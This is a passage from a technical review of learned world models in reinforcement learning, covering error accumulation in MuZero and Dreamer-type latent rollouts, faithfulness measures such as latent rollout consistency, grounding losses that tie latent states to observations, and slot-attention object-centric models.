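In Go and Gomoku, the error was much lower for $N=15$ than for $N=1$, even though the longer average includes states further from any real observation. In Pong, $N$ made no significant difference. The Gomoku curves for $N=15$ and $N=30$ were almost identical, but most Gomoku games are too short to test an average over 30 steps. The first version of the study included this measurement only for Gomoku. Guei and colleagues added Go and Pong in the July 2025 revision, but not Breakout or Ms. Pacman.

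By the formula, $N=1$ always involves a single unrolled step, however late in the game it begins. But the paper attributes the rise of the $N=1$ curve over the course of a game to longer unrolling. Unless the curve was calculated differently, the rise shows only that the model is less accurate in later positions.

The fall in error for Go and Gomoku is real evidence that many of the errors there fluctuate around zero. Averaging can't remove an error that all the values have in common. If $\mu$ is a move's true value, $b$ is the shared error and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error in the $i$-th evaluation, the search's average is

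$$\bar X=\mu+b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i.$$

More simulations shrink the last term but do not change $b$. Suppose move A is worth 0.5 and move B is worth 0.4, but the model overvalues everything after B by 0.2. The random errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the search evaluates each move once and picks the higher result, it correctly chooses A about 41% of the time. If it averages 100 evaluations of each move, it chooses A only about 1% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes hid the bias.

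If the model overvalued both moves by 0.2, the search would still rank them correctly, but errors that differ between moves can change the ranking. Pong may be an example of the first case. Guei and colleagues infer that its unrolled values are consistently too high or too low, within a limited range.

Their theoretical argument doesn't rule out such a bias. They start from a proof that a standard form of tree search eventually finds the best move, and show that the proof still works if the average error goes to zero. But they only assume, based on the Go and Gomoku measurements, that the average error tends to fall as the search adds more values, and Pong already doesn't fit that assumption.

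Errors in a search tree probably cancel less well than errors along a recorded game, for two reasons. First, all the states below a move descend from the same first unrolled state, so a mistake in that state can affect every value in the average. Second, the search returns more often to moves whose values look high, including those that look high by mistake. If ten moves are equally good and their first evaluations have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best-looking move will be overvalued by 0.46 on average. Further visits will correct this only if their errors differ from the first one.

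### Larger searches

As a more practical test, Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations in the trained agents' searches, using the result at 400 simulations as the standard for each game. Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with larger searches, while Pong results did not change. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, more than a hundred times as many as in training.

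The Pong result is not very informative because the agent already averaged about 20 of a possible 21 points. Results in the other four games fit the decoded images, with deeper trees helping in games with better unrolls and hurting in those with worse ones. On their project page, Guei and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than in the paper's summary, that MuZero corrects inaccuracies "up to a certain depth", beyond which further simulations can hurt performance.

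A search can improve with more simulations even if it isn't correcting the model's errors, because the gain from finding better moves may be larger than the harm from drift. Measuring that harm requires a comparison with a search that uses the real rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues made this comparison in Go, where they gave MuZero and AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches used in training. MuZero matched AlphaZero throughout that range, so any errors in the learned model did not noticeably reduce the benefit of a longer search in full-sized Go.

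Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search helped much less in Atari games. The average score over 57 games rose until about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and declined slightly. They suspected that the model was less accurate in Atari games than in Go. Guei and colleagues likewise suggest that accumulated value errors explain the losses in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Neither group compared these searches with searches in the real emulator.

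Search may also perform poorly for reasons other than an inaccurate model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, a similar agent that learns a dynamics model but normally acts without searching. The two models were about equally accurate. Searching three steps ahead improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 simulated control tasks but made MR.Q worse on all 12.

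Chang and colleagues traced the drop in performance to overestimated values. The value network had learned to evaluate the policy network's actions, but search chose actions that the policy network would not have chosen, and the value estimates became too high. To correct this, they trained ten value networks and used the lowest of their estimates, along with a few smaller changes. On a separate set of five tasks, search had cut MR.Q's normalised score from 1.46 to 0.67, and the modified agent scored 1.54 with search. On the wider set of control tasks that included the original 12, these changes recovered most of the loss, but the agent still did slightly worse than MR.Q without search.

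MuZero is less prone to this problem because its policy network learns to imitate the search and its Atari value targets include the search's estimates. But a search with thousands of simulations may still reach states that training searches with 18 simulations never did, and the value network could overrate those states even if the dynamics function predicted them perfectly. Running the same search in the Atari emulator, with the same policy and value networks, would help separate this cause from drift. If large searches still lowered the score there, drift could not be the whole explanation.

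## Tests in simple simulators where the true state is known

In a simulated pendulum, a researcher can read the true state at any moment and replay any sequence of actions exactly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, used this to check DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not MuZero, on three control tasks. They chose easy tasks, reasoning that a model that can't learn the dynamics of a swinging pole is unlikely to learn anything harder.

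### Two conditions for a faithful model

Let $f$ be the environment's true transition function, $\hat f$ the model's dynamics function, and $r$ the map from a true state to its latent state, by way of the observation and the encoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

1. $\hat f(r(s),a)=r(f(s,a))$ for every state $s$ and action $a$.
2. $r(s_1)\neq r(s_2)$ whenever $s_1\neq s_2$.

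The first condition is that encoding the current state and then predicting the effect of an action gives the same latent state as taking the action and then encoding the result. The predictions of a model that meets this condition never drift from the encoded states. The second condition is that no two true states share a latent state.

Both faulty models of the two-room maze fail this test, even though a planner using either one collects the full reward. The swapped model breaks the first condition, and the merged model breaks the second. Most MDP homomorphisms would also fail, because they merge states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require the whole true state because they want a model that works for any task in the same environment. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each learn a single task, so breaking the second condition is not necessarily a fault in them.

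### Latent rollout consistency

To measure the first condition, the researchers take $N$ recorded episodes. They encode the start of each one, unroll the model for $H$ steps with the recorded actions, and compare the result $\hat z_e$ with $z_e$, the encoding of what really happened in episode $e$. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is an $R^2$ score, which they compute for each entry of the latent state and then average, giving more weight to entries that vary more. The weights cancel, and the score reduces to

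$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_{e=1}^{N}\lVert z_e-\hat z_e\rVert^2}{\sum_{e=1}^{N}\lVert z_e-\bar z\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average encoding over all episodes at that step. The scale is the same as for a probe's $R^2$, so exact prediction scores 100%.

A model can get a high LRC by discarding whatever is hard to predict. Suppose the pole's colour differs between episodes but never changes during one. If the encoder kept only the colour and the dynamics function copied its input, the LRC would be 100%, but the encoded state would contain no information about motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train nonlinear probes to read each true variable from the encoded state. Accurate probes support the second condition but can't prove it.

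LRC also depends on the units of the latent state. If a model has two latent entries, one with variance 1 that it predicts perfectly and one with variance 9 that it can't predict at all, its LRC is 10%. If the encoder made the first entry ten times larger, LRC would rise to 92% with no improvement in the predictions. Each model learns its own units during training, so LRC gives only a rough comparison between two kinds of agent.

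### Noise in a perfect model

To find out which measures detect which faults, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a planner for CartPole, where a cart must swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The planner used the real simulator as its world model. Before each move, it tried 50 random action sequences, each 50 steps long, and took the first action of the best one. The researchers then added noise to one part at a time, at 15 levels.

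Adding noise to the dynamics lowered both reward and the 30-step LRC, but probes still recovered the true state perfectly because this noise affects only predictions. In a second version, the planner worked with a nonlinear but invertible transformation of the true state. A linear probe did badly here even without noise, when the planner's model was perfect. Reward again rose and fell with LRC.

The third version had exact dynamics and a noisy encoder. LRC collapsed, but reward could stay high. A small error in the starting state grows over 30 steps, even in a perfect simulator, but the planner can correct its course because it encodes the situation again before each decision. A slightly imprecise encoder can therefore produce a low LRC that exaggerates the harm to control.

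### High reward with poor predictions, and the reverse

For the main experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each agent on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a pole with a motor at its pivot) and Reacher. They trained separate versions on the true state and on images, with four runs of each, for a total of 72 models. For every environment, they recorded 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps, with random forces that varied smoothly over time.

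The table shows the results for CartPole, where the reward can reach 1,000. Velocity error is the probe's error as a percentage of the shuffled-label control's error. The rewards for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 from pixels on this task come from *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory.

| Agent | Input | LRC, 10 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
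| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% | 871 |
| DreamerV3 | Pixels | 63.8% | 9.5% | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Pixels | 29.6% | 11.5% | 894 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% | 757 |
| LeWM | Pixels | 96.7% | 10.2% | 151 |

With pixel observations, TD-MPC2 solves the task even though its model predicts its own latent states poorly. LeWM predicts its own latent states accurately but fails the task, so ranking the two models by reward alone would put the less accurate one first.

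TD-MPC2 can succeed despite its poor dynamics function partly because it usually plans only three steps ahead and relies on its value network for everything later, so errors at step ten do not enter its search. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may also hold predictive information that makes up for the poor dynamics function, which would fit with what P-learning recovers from action values. DreamerV3 chooses actions from encoded states, so its prediction errors can do harm only during training.

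LeWM has no policy and relies on planning. To help it, its usual measure, the latent distance to the goal, was replaced with one that decoded each predicted state into true variables, and the reported result was the best of several planners. The version trained on pixels still failed. This may be because an LRC of 96.7% is less accurate than it sounds. It leaves a typical error of 18% of the latent states' spread after only ten steps, compared with about 2% at most for the version trained on true states.

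### Supplying the velocities

Across the three environments, probes read positions from most models with 0 to 7% error. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were much higher in the pixel-trained models, which had to infer velocity from several frames or from memory.

To find out how much of the gap this explains, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models whose encoders received the true velocities as well as pixels. The models received no velocities while unrolling, so the dynamics function had to keep track of them.

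TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, compared with 97.4% when it was trained on true states. The gain didn't last over longer rollouts. A version given one frame and the true velocities scored 79.5% after ten steps but only 5.0% after thirty, when the model trained on true states still scored 83.4%. TD-MPC2's reward barely changed, and LeWM's rose only from 151 to 178, even though its LRC rose to 99.6%. The researchers point out that swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so good predictions over that span may not be enough to plan it.

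The paper reports that giving DreamerV3 the velocities had no effect, but its table shows the ten-step LRC falling from 63.8% to 37.9%. The velocity error fell only from 9.5% to 8.1%, so most of the added information seems not to have reached the latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspect a design mismatch, because the posterior receives the velocities but the prior does not. The experiment therefore can't show how much missing velocity matters for DreamerV3.

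As a control, the researchers also trained TD-MPC2 and LeWM on single frames without velocities. The velocity error rose to about 130%, so a probe could no longer recover velocity at all. LeWM's ten-step LRC was still 79.4%. Little changes on the screen in ten steps, so a latent state that mostly records positions is easy to predict. Because a real model can therefore have a high LRC without representing velocity, they also plot the score for predicting that nothing changes. Averaged over the agents, the LRC of the pixel-trained models fell towards that baseline as the rollouts got longer.

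### Scrambling the true state

Images are also a complicated nonlinear function of the true state. To test the effect of this alone, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider returned to CartPole's five true variables, including velocities, and passed them through a fixed network of up to three layers before the encoder. The network was invertible, so it removed no information, and any loss of performance had to come from the harder coordinates.

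LeWM's LRC and reward both fell as the researchers added layers, and it solved the task only with zero or one layer. According to the paper's appendix, the nonlinearity sits between layers, so a single layer is a linear change of coordinates. LeWM therefore solved the task when the state was transformed linearly but failed once the transformation was nonlinear, even though the state had only five numbers.

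Small differences in the probe's position error accompanied large differences in reward. With one layer, the error was about 0.5% and LeWM solved the task. LeWM failed with two layers, where the error was above 1.5%, and from pixels, where it was slightly above 1%. Velocity errors also differed between these models, so position error may not be the cause.

### Random test actions and a planner's actions

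The test episodes used random actions, but an agent chooses its own actions, and a planner searches for unusual ones. Schmidt and colleagues found a case where this difference may have mattered. They trained LeWM on random play in Reacher and measured an LRC of 95.2% over one second (five model steps). But its reward was only 21 out of 1,000, and it reached only 14.7% of goals 25 frames ahead. They suggest that the planner steered the arm into states that are rare in random play, where the model's predictions were poor. This is probably not the whole explanation, because another copy of LeWM, trained on a different set of random play, reached 81.6% of the same kind of goals with an LRC of 0% on the test episodes.

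Schmidt and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, equivariance accuracy, which measures how often the predicted latent state is closer to the encoding of the correct future frame than to that of any other candidate, including 512 randomly drawn frames. Their model, world2vec, trains on rollouts of up to 40 steps. On CartPole from pixels, one version had an LRC of 97.7% after 50 steps but an equivariance accuracy of only 39%, and its reward was 232. In their ablations, another version had an LRC of 89%, but a probe recovered only 39% of the variance in the true state.

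The stricter score also doesn't reliably show whether a model is good enough for planning. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the pixels with positions and angles scrambled by five layers, world2vec's accuracy was 35–50%, about the same as from pixels, and its LRC was lower. It still solved the task, with a reward of about 700.

### Comparisons with the real simulator

LRC compares a model's predictions with its own encodings. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2's predictions on Pendulum with the simulator itself, using a linear map from latent states to observations. They trained 35 models with seven settings. Their score is 1 for a perfect path and 0 for a prediction that nothing moves, and it tolerates timing errors when the path has the right shape.

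The study also compared TD-MPC2 with a memoriser, which looked up the most similar recorded observation and replayed what had followed it. After ten steps, TD-MPC2's average score ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the settings, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the memoriser. The difference was statistically significant for six of the seven settings. After 25 steps, TD-MPC2 did not do significantly better than predicting no movement under any of the settings.

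For comparison, Francisco and colleagues ran the true simulator with wrong physical constants. After ten steps, TD-MPC2 with its standard setting scored 0.58, about the same as simulators in which gravity could be wrong by a factor of up to 2.7. The researchers warn against treating this as a measure of how much physics the model has learned.

In a second test, they changed part of the latent state to represent a different starting state and compared the model's response with the simulator's. After ten steps the average error was between 1.3 and 1.6 times the size of the true response, so a model that didn't respond at all would have been more accurate. The starting states had unusually high speeds, and the linear map may miss information the model represents nonlinearly. Even so, the result agrees with what Vakalis found when changing the actions of LeWM's simulated robot.

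### Errors under the agent's own policy

Dreamer's actor chooses the actions in its imagined trajectories, so a test with random actions may be unfair to it. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) let trained Dreamer-type agents act in imagination for 50 steps, then ran the same actions in the real simulator. They used CartPole and three simulated robots, with five training runs for each, and added a decoder to read body positions from the latent state. The gap between the imagined and real positions grew steadily. Dreamer normally imagines only about a third as many steps, so the later errors would not affect its training.

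Berger and colleagues also tested a common warning signal, disagreement between networks, which usually marks situations that the training data covers badly. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the predictions differed. Disagreement detected unfamiliar starting states, but as the rollout went on, it fell quickly to its normal level while the error continued to grow.

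Berger and colleagues' explanation is that imagined sequences drift towards situations that were common in training, where the networks agree, whether or not the real environment would reach them. These situations also tend to have high rewards, because a trained agent performs well most of the time. The agents' models did overestimate rewards in imagined sequences, but predicted them accurately when each step started from a newly encoded state. The evidence for the drift itself is a set of two-dimensional plots, and Berger and colleagues present the drift as an observation rather than a firm finding.

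Some of the error may follow a pattern that researchers can correct. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) looked for a quantity that stays nearly constant as a pendulum swings, as energy does without friction. The candidates were polynomials of the latent entries in a DreamerV3 world model trained on pendulum video. Keeping the quantity it found constant in imagined sequences made them more accurate. However, the survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies for compounding errors help but none eliminates them.

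### Frozen models in Atari games

Agents can also earn high reward with weak world models in harder environments. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents on Pong, froze their world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the new policies in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

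| Agent | Original policy | Policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In sequences generated by the frozen models, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason. DreamerV3's new policies also did worse than the originals in 23 of 26 Atari games. Each agent had only one training run, but the drops in Pong were large.

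Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from a poor model as long as the model keeps changing. In normal training, new experience corrects the model errors that a policy exploits, but a frozen model keeps those errors. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, and Simulus did not get worse, so constant correction can explain only part of why agents learn from poor models.

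## Training losses that tie latent states to observations

MuZero's loss leaves its unrolled states free to drift away from the encoded states of the same moments. To prevent this, researchers have added grounding objectives, which are training losses that tie latent states to real observations. A reconstruction loss trains a decoder $d$ to redraw each observation from the unrolled state for that moment. A matching loss, also known as a consistency loss, compares the unrolled state with the encoded one directly:

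$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert o_{t+k}-d(s_t^k)\big\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert s_{t+k}^0-s_t^k\big\rVert^2$$

Training adds one or both of these to MuZero's usual loss, each multiplied by a weight.

A reconstruction loss forces the unrolled state to keep the information the decoder needs to reproduce the screen. It doesn't force unrolled and encoded states to be alike, because the decoder can learn to map two different states to the same screen. A loss that matches the two states makes them alike, but it doesn't force either to contain useful information.

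### How matching can empty the latent state

A matching loss on its own permits collapse, because it is zero if the encoder and the dynamics function both return the same constant vector for every input. Shrinkage is a milder version of this problem. If both functions divide their outputs by ten, the squared loss falls by a factor of 100 although the predictions are no better.

MuZero's other losses help keep latent states distinct, since the value network can't compute different values from identical states. This protection is weak early in training when rewards are rare.

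The simplest remedy for collapse is to stop the gradient on the target. In their MountainCar experiments, de Vries and colleagues held the later encoded states fixed when computing the matching loss, so that it only moved the unrolled states towards the encoded ones. This removes the most direct route to collapse, but a constant encoder would still have zero loss. Maes and colleagues note that the theory of why stopping the gradient works is still limited, and the proof by Ni and colleagues covers only a linear model.

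Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, combined a stopped gradient with two small extra networks. They took this arrangement from SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels, and used it in EfficientZero, their variant of MuZero:

$$L_{\text{sim}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\!\Big(P_2\big(P_1(s_t^k)\big),\ \mathrm{sg}\big(P_1(s_{t+k}^0)\big)\Big)$$

The projector $P_1$ processes both states, and the predictor $P_2$ processes only the unrolled one. The search uses neither network. The loss compares the directions of the projected vectors, which constrains the latent states less than comparing them directly would. EfficientZero's latent state has 2,304 entries and the projector's output has 1,024, so the loss cannot detect some differences between unrolled and encoded states. The value network takes the full latent state as input, so these differences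 could still affect its output.

Other methods make collapse costly. LeWM, the model that plans towards a goal image, uses no stopped gradients. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{LeWM}}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted encoding, $z_{t+1}$ the real one and $Z$ a batch of encodings. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. Under a constant encoder, all the values along a direction coincide, which gives a large penalty. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the values follow a standard bell curve in every direction, the whole distribution is Gaussian. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies the same penalty within several random subspaces of the latent space.

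An inverse-dynamics loss, like the one in DA-LeWM, also discourages collapse, because no network can infer the agent's action from two encodings that are always the same. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes the Sensorimotor World Model, which keeps LeWM's networks but relies on this loss instead of the Gaussian penalty. However, the encoder could still leave out things that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

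### Adding the losses to MuZero

De Vries and colleagues tried both kinds of loss on two small control tasks. In their version of CartPole, the agent must balance a pole and receives a reward at every step. They varied the loss weight, the unroll length and the size of the latent state. Unmodified MuZero solved CartPole in roughly 75% of runs, and neither loss improved on that. With a medium loss weight, agents trained with either loss did somewhat worse.

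On MountainCar, where reward comes only at the goal, both losses sped up learning, and the matching loss helped more than the reconstruction loss. All the agents reached the same final performance. De Vries and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards quickly structure the latent space, so extra losses help mainly when rewards are rare. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two tasks, which differ in many other ways.

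Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, about two hours of play. They normalised scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. Removing the matching loss cut the mean score from 1.94 to 0.88 and the median from 1.09 to 0.34, a bigger drop than removing either of EfficientZero's other two main changes caused. Without the loss, scores fell in 21 games, rose in four and stayed the same in one. Image augmentation, which they used alongside the loss, made little difference in most of the eight games they checked.

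Scores for single games are much less reliable. Without the matching loss, the agent scored 237 on Breakout in one set of results and 12 in another.

This ablation also leaves open what matching would do for MuZero by itself, without EfficientZero's other changes. Popovici (2025), in *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, tested exactly that, adding one loss at a time with EfficientZero's weight of 2. These are the average scores after about 100,000 steps:

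| Game | Runs | MuZero | With matching | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| Breakout | 5 | 65.8 | 87.6 | 44.6 |
| Ms. Pacman | 5 | 923 | 649 | 644 |

Matching helped in two games and hurt in the third, while reconstruction helped little or did harm. These results are tentative. In Pong, final scores from single runs with matching ranged from −6.9 to 20.4. Weights of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave average scores of 7.1, 9.0, 12.1, 3.7, 11.7 and 0.2 respectively, which look more like noise than a trend.

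Popovici's baseline, an unmodified MuZero, averaged 7.4 in Pong, but Ye and colleagues' MuZero baseline averaged −6.7. This gap between two implementations of the same agent is three times the improvement Popovici got from matching. Some of EfficientZero's large improvement over MuZero may therefore come from implementation details, although the ablation within EfficientZero avoids this problem.

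In *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision*, Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021) also tried to improve MuZero's performance with various combinations of the two losses.

### Dreamer without its decoder

Dreamer has both kinds of loss from the start. To find out which training signals matter, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from shaping DreamerV3's latent states. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, so the reward and value gradients alone trained DreamerV3's latent states poorly.

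This doesn't mean that an agent has to redraw pixels. Several successors have replaced the decoder with another loss computed from observations:

- *R2-Dreamer* (2026) aligns the latent state with an embedding of the current frame and penalises redundancy between dimensions. It leaves the rest of DreamerV3 unchanged, and reports better robustness and less computation.
- *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts a continuous, deterministic representation of the observation. It matches the Dreamer version with a decoder on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, but only if this prediction loss is present.
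- *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) uses a Transformer to predict the encoding of the next frame. The resulting agent does better on tasks in DeepMind Lab that require memory and navigation, and about as well as strong baselines on simulated control.

World models trained without a decoder still need the loss that replaces it. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes a world model without reconstruction, tested on five Atari games. Removing the loss that encourages consistency over time significantly reduced performance in most of them. Dreamer-type agents seem to need a training signal richer than reward, and reconstructing the frame is one way to provide it.

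These results are all scores, so they show that an agent can play well without a decoder, but not whether its latent states contain more or less information about the true state than Dreamer's do.

### Walls that look alike

Reconstruction can also place the wrong states close together. In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained world models on recorded walks through two fixed 3D mazes and a fixed Minecraft map. Nothing in these environments is random, so each starting point and sequence of actions has one correct future.

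The baseline learned its latent space with an ordinary autoencoder, trained mainly to reconstruct frames. In long rollouts its imagined view got stuck at walls of one colour, sometimes for thousands of frames. Xia and colleagues think the model was "teleporting" between distant places that look alike. Reconstructing two pink walls takes almost the same information, so the autoencoder gives them similar latent states, and a small prediction error can move the model from one to the other.

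To check whether the dynamics network was the source of the error, Xia and colleagues trained the same architecture with the true position and heading as its latent state. Its error stayed close to zero throughout the 63-step test. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the geometry of the latent space. I think the experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the dynamics are easy to learn in the right coordinates. True coordinates differ from the autoencoder's latent state in content as well as geometry. For example, they determine which pink wall the agent is facing, while a view of the wall may not.

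Their remedy, GRWM, gives the encoder a window of recent frames and adds two terms to the reconstruction loss. With $p$ standing for a latent state after projection and scaling to length 1, they are

$$L_{\text{slow}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert,\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log \mathbb E\,e^{-2\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2}.$$

The slowness loss averages over pairs of moments from the same short stretch of a recording and pulls their vectors together. On its own, it would favour collapse, where all the vectors coincide. The uniformity loss averages over pairs from different recordings and pushes their vectors apart, as contrastive methods generally do. Its highest possible value is 0, when all the vectors coincide, and it is −4 when every pair is at right angles, which makes the squared distance 2.

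| Environment | Probe error, autoencoder | Probe error, GRWM |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| Large maze | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| Minecraft map | 0.137 | 0.081 |

Nonlinear probes recovered position and heading more accurately from GRWM's encoded states, and rollouts improved with all three dynamics networks that Xia and colleagues tried. This is direct evidence that both encoded and unrolled states corresponded more closely to the environment. Some of the gain may come from the window of frames rather than the two losses. The model that used true coordinates remained far more accurate. Xia and colleagues did not test whether an agent could plan better with GRWM.

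### What each loss can miss

Reconstruction captured small objects poorly in Popovici's Pong agent, whose decoded frames showed the score and the boundary lines first. The paddles and ball became clearer later in training but still had visible flaws at the end. Guei and colleagues raised the weight on their decoder's loss to 25 for Atari games and still got Breakout frames with no ball. They could not keep raising it because large weights sometimes caused spikes in the decoder's loss that damaged both play and the decoded images.

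A latent-matching loss trains the dynamics model to predict the encoder's output for the next observation. It doesn't require reconstructing pixels, so in Pong the encoder can leave out the scoreboard, but it can also leave out the ball. If the loss also trains the encoder, it favours features that are easy to predict, and the ball is harder to predict than the background. Stopping the gradient through the target reduces this pressure but doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the ball.

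LeWM shows that a visible variable can get lost this way. Maes and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that moves a cube, and compared it with DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. Both models encoded the position of the arm's tip well. But a nonlinear probe's estimates of the tip's rotation had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values for DINO-WM and only 0.21 for LeWM. SIGReg kept LeWM's encodings spread out, but it doesn't determine which facts they contain.

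MuZero's reward and value losses favour latent states that capture whatever affects the outcome of the game, even a ball two pixels wide. But these losses provide little training signal until the agent has seen enough rewards, and they allow predicted latent states to drift from the encodings of actual observations. This is a good reason to combine the reward and value losses with one that matches predicted states to those encodings, as EfficientZero does. It is a weaker reason to add a decoder to MuZero, at least when data are scarce, judging by Popovici's results.

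### Faster learning and closer correspondence

A higher score after 100,000 steps might mean that the agent plans with a more accurate model, or that the encoder learned useful features sooner, which would help even an agent that never planned.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Before EfficientZero, the best agent on the same 26 games was SPR, which added a similar matching loss to an agent that doesn't use its learned model for planning. Ye and colleagues list mean scores of 0.70 for SPR, 0.56 for their own MuZero and 0.36 for DrQ, which uses image augmentation but no matching loss. These agents differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but a matching loss seems able to help even without search.

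The matching loss also improved EfficientZero's unrolled states. Ye and colleagues froze two agents, one trained with the loss and one without, and used a decoder to turn their latent states back into frames. Encoded states gave good images in both agents, but unrolled states gave recognisable images only in the agent trained with the loss.

The other agent's unrolled states may still have contained the information missing from the failed images. Ye and colleagues describe the decoder as a mirror image of the encoder that recovers the frame from an encoded state, so it may have been unable to read unrolled states that lay in a different part of the latent space, like those in MountainCar. They describe the problem as a shift between the distributions of encoded and unrolled states. Either way, matching brought the unrolled states closer to the encoded ones, but it is unknown how much of the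 gain in score came from that.

Latent states can also correspond more closely to observations with no visible effect on play. Guei and colleagues trained agents with four decoder weights, each with and without matching. The settings that gave clearer Breakout frames had little effect on scores, which stayed between 331 and 384. Agents with matching scored about 6% higher on average than those without, while larger decoder weights gave no consistent benefit.

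In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every setting, except for a few misplaced stones around a ko (a position where the rules forbid an immediate recapture) when the decoder's weight was below 1. Playing strength ranged from 919 to 1,131 Elo. The weakest and strongest agents were both trained without matching, with decoder weights of 0.5 and 0.1, so the strongest agent was one of those that misplaced stones.

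MuZero still played well with a decoder in all five games that Guei and colleagues studied. With their chosen settings, adding the decoder raised the average score in Ms. Pacman from 3,733 to 4,529, lowered it in Breakout from 383 to 359, and hardly changed it in Pong. This is encouraging for someone who mainly wants to inspect a MuZero agent's latent states, because the decoder seems to do little harm to the agent's play.

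Maes and colleagues found the opposite mismatch on Two-Room, a task where a dot must pass through a door to reach a target. LeWM planned worse there than PLDM, an earlier model with a seven-term loss, although linear probes recovered the dot's position equally well from both (correlation 0.996). They suggest that SIGReg may leave the latent space badly organised because it pushes data that vary in very few dimensions to fill 192. They also suggest that the fault may lie in the dynamics model or the planner, which a probe of encoded states would not detect.

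## World models that represent objects separately

Reconstruction and matching losses influence what information a latent state contains, but they don't specify how that information is arranged. In DreamerV3, the position of the ball in Pong may depend on many codes that also describe the paddles and the score. Object-centric world models instead divide the latent state into a set of vectors called slots, and training is supposed to give each object its own slot. In Pong, there would be one slot for the ball, one for each paddle and one for the background.

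Representing objects separately has two advantages. A rule learned for one block applies to every block, because the same small networks predict them all. A researcher can also display a slot, see what it covers and perhaps edit it.

### Slot attention

Most of these models find their objects with slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced for still images. It works as follows:

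1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $x_n$, one for each patch, which also encode the patch's position.
2. Each slot $s_k$ starts as a random draw from one learned distribution.
3. For every patch, the network scores the match with each slot and converts the scores into shares that sum to one across the slots.
4. Each slot averages the features of all patches, weighted by its shares.
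5. A small recurrent network, the same for all slots, combines this average with the slot's previous contents. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, usually three times in all.

With learned linear maps $k$, $q$ and $v$ into a space of dimension $D$, steps 3 and 4 are

$$A_{n,k}=\frac{e^{M_{n,k}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{n,l}}},\quad M_{n,k}=\frac{k(x_n)\cdot q(s_k)}{\sqrt D},\qquad u_k=\sum_n\frac{A_{n,k}}{\sum_m A_{m,k}}\,v(x_n).$$

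If a patch scores 3 with one slot and 0 with another, the slots get 95% and 5% of the patch. A slot that already has part of the ball matches the rest of the ball better in the next round, so the other slots lose those patches.

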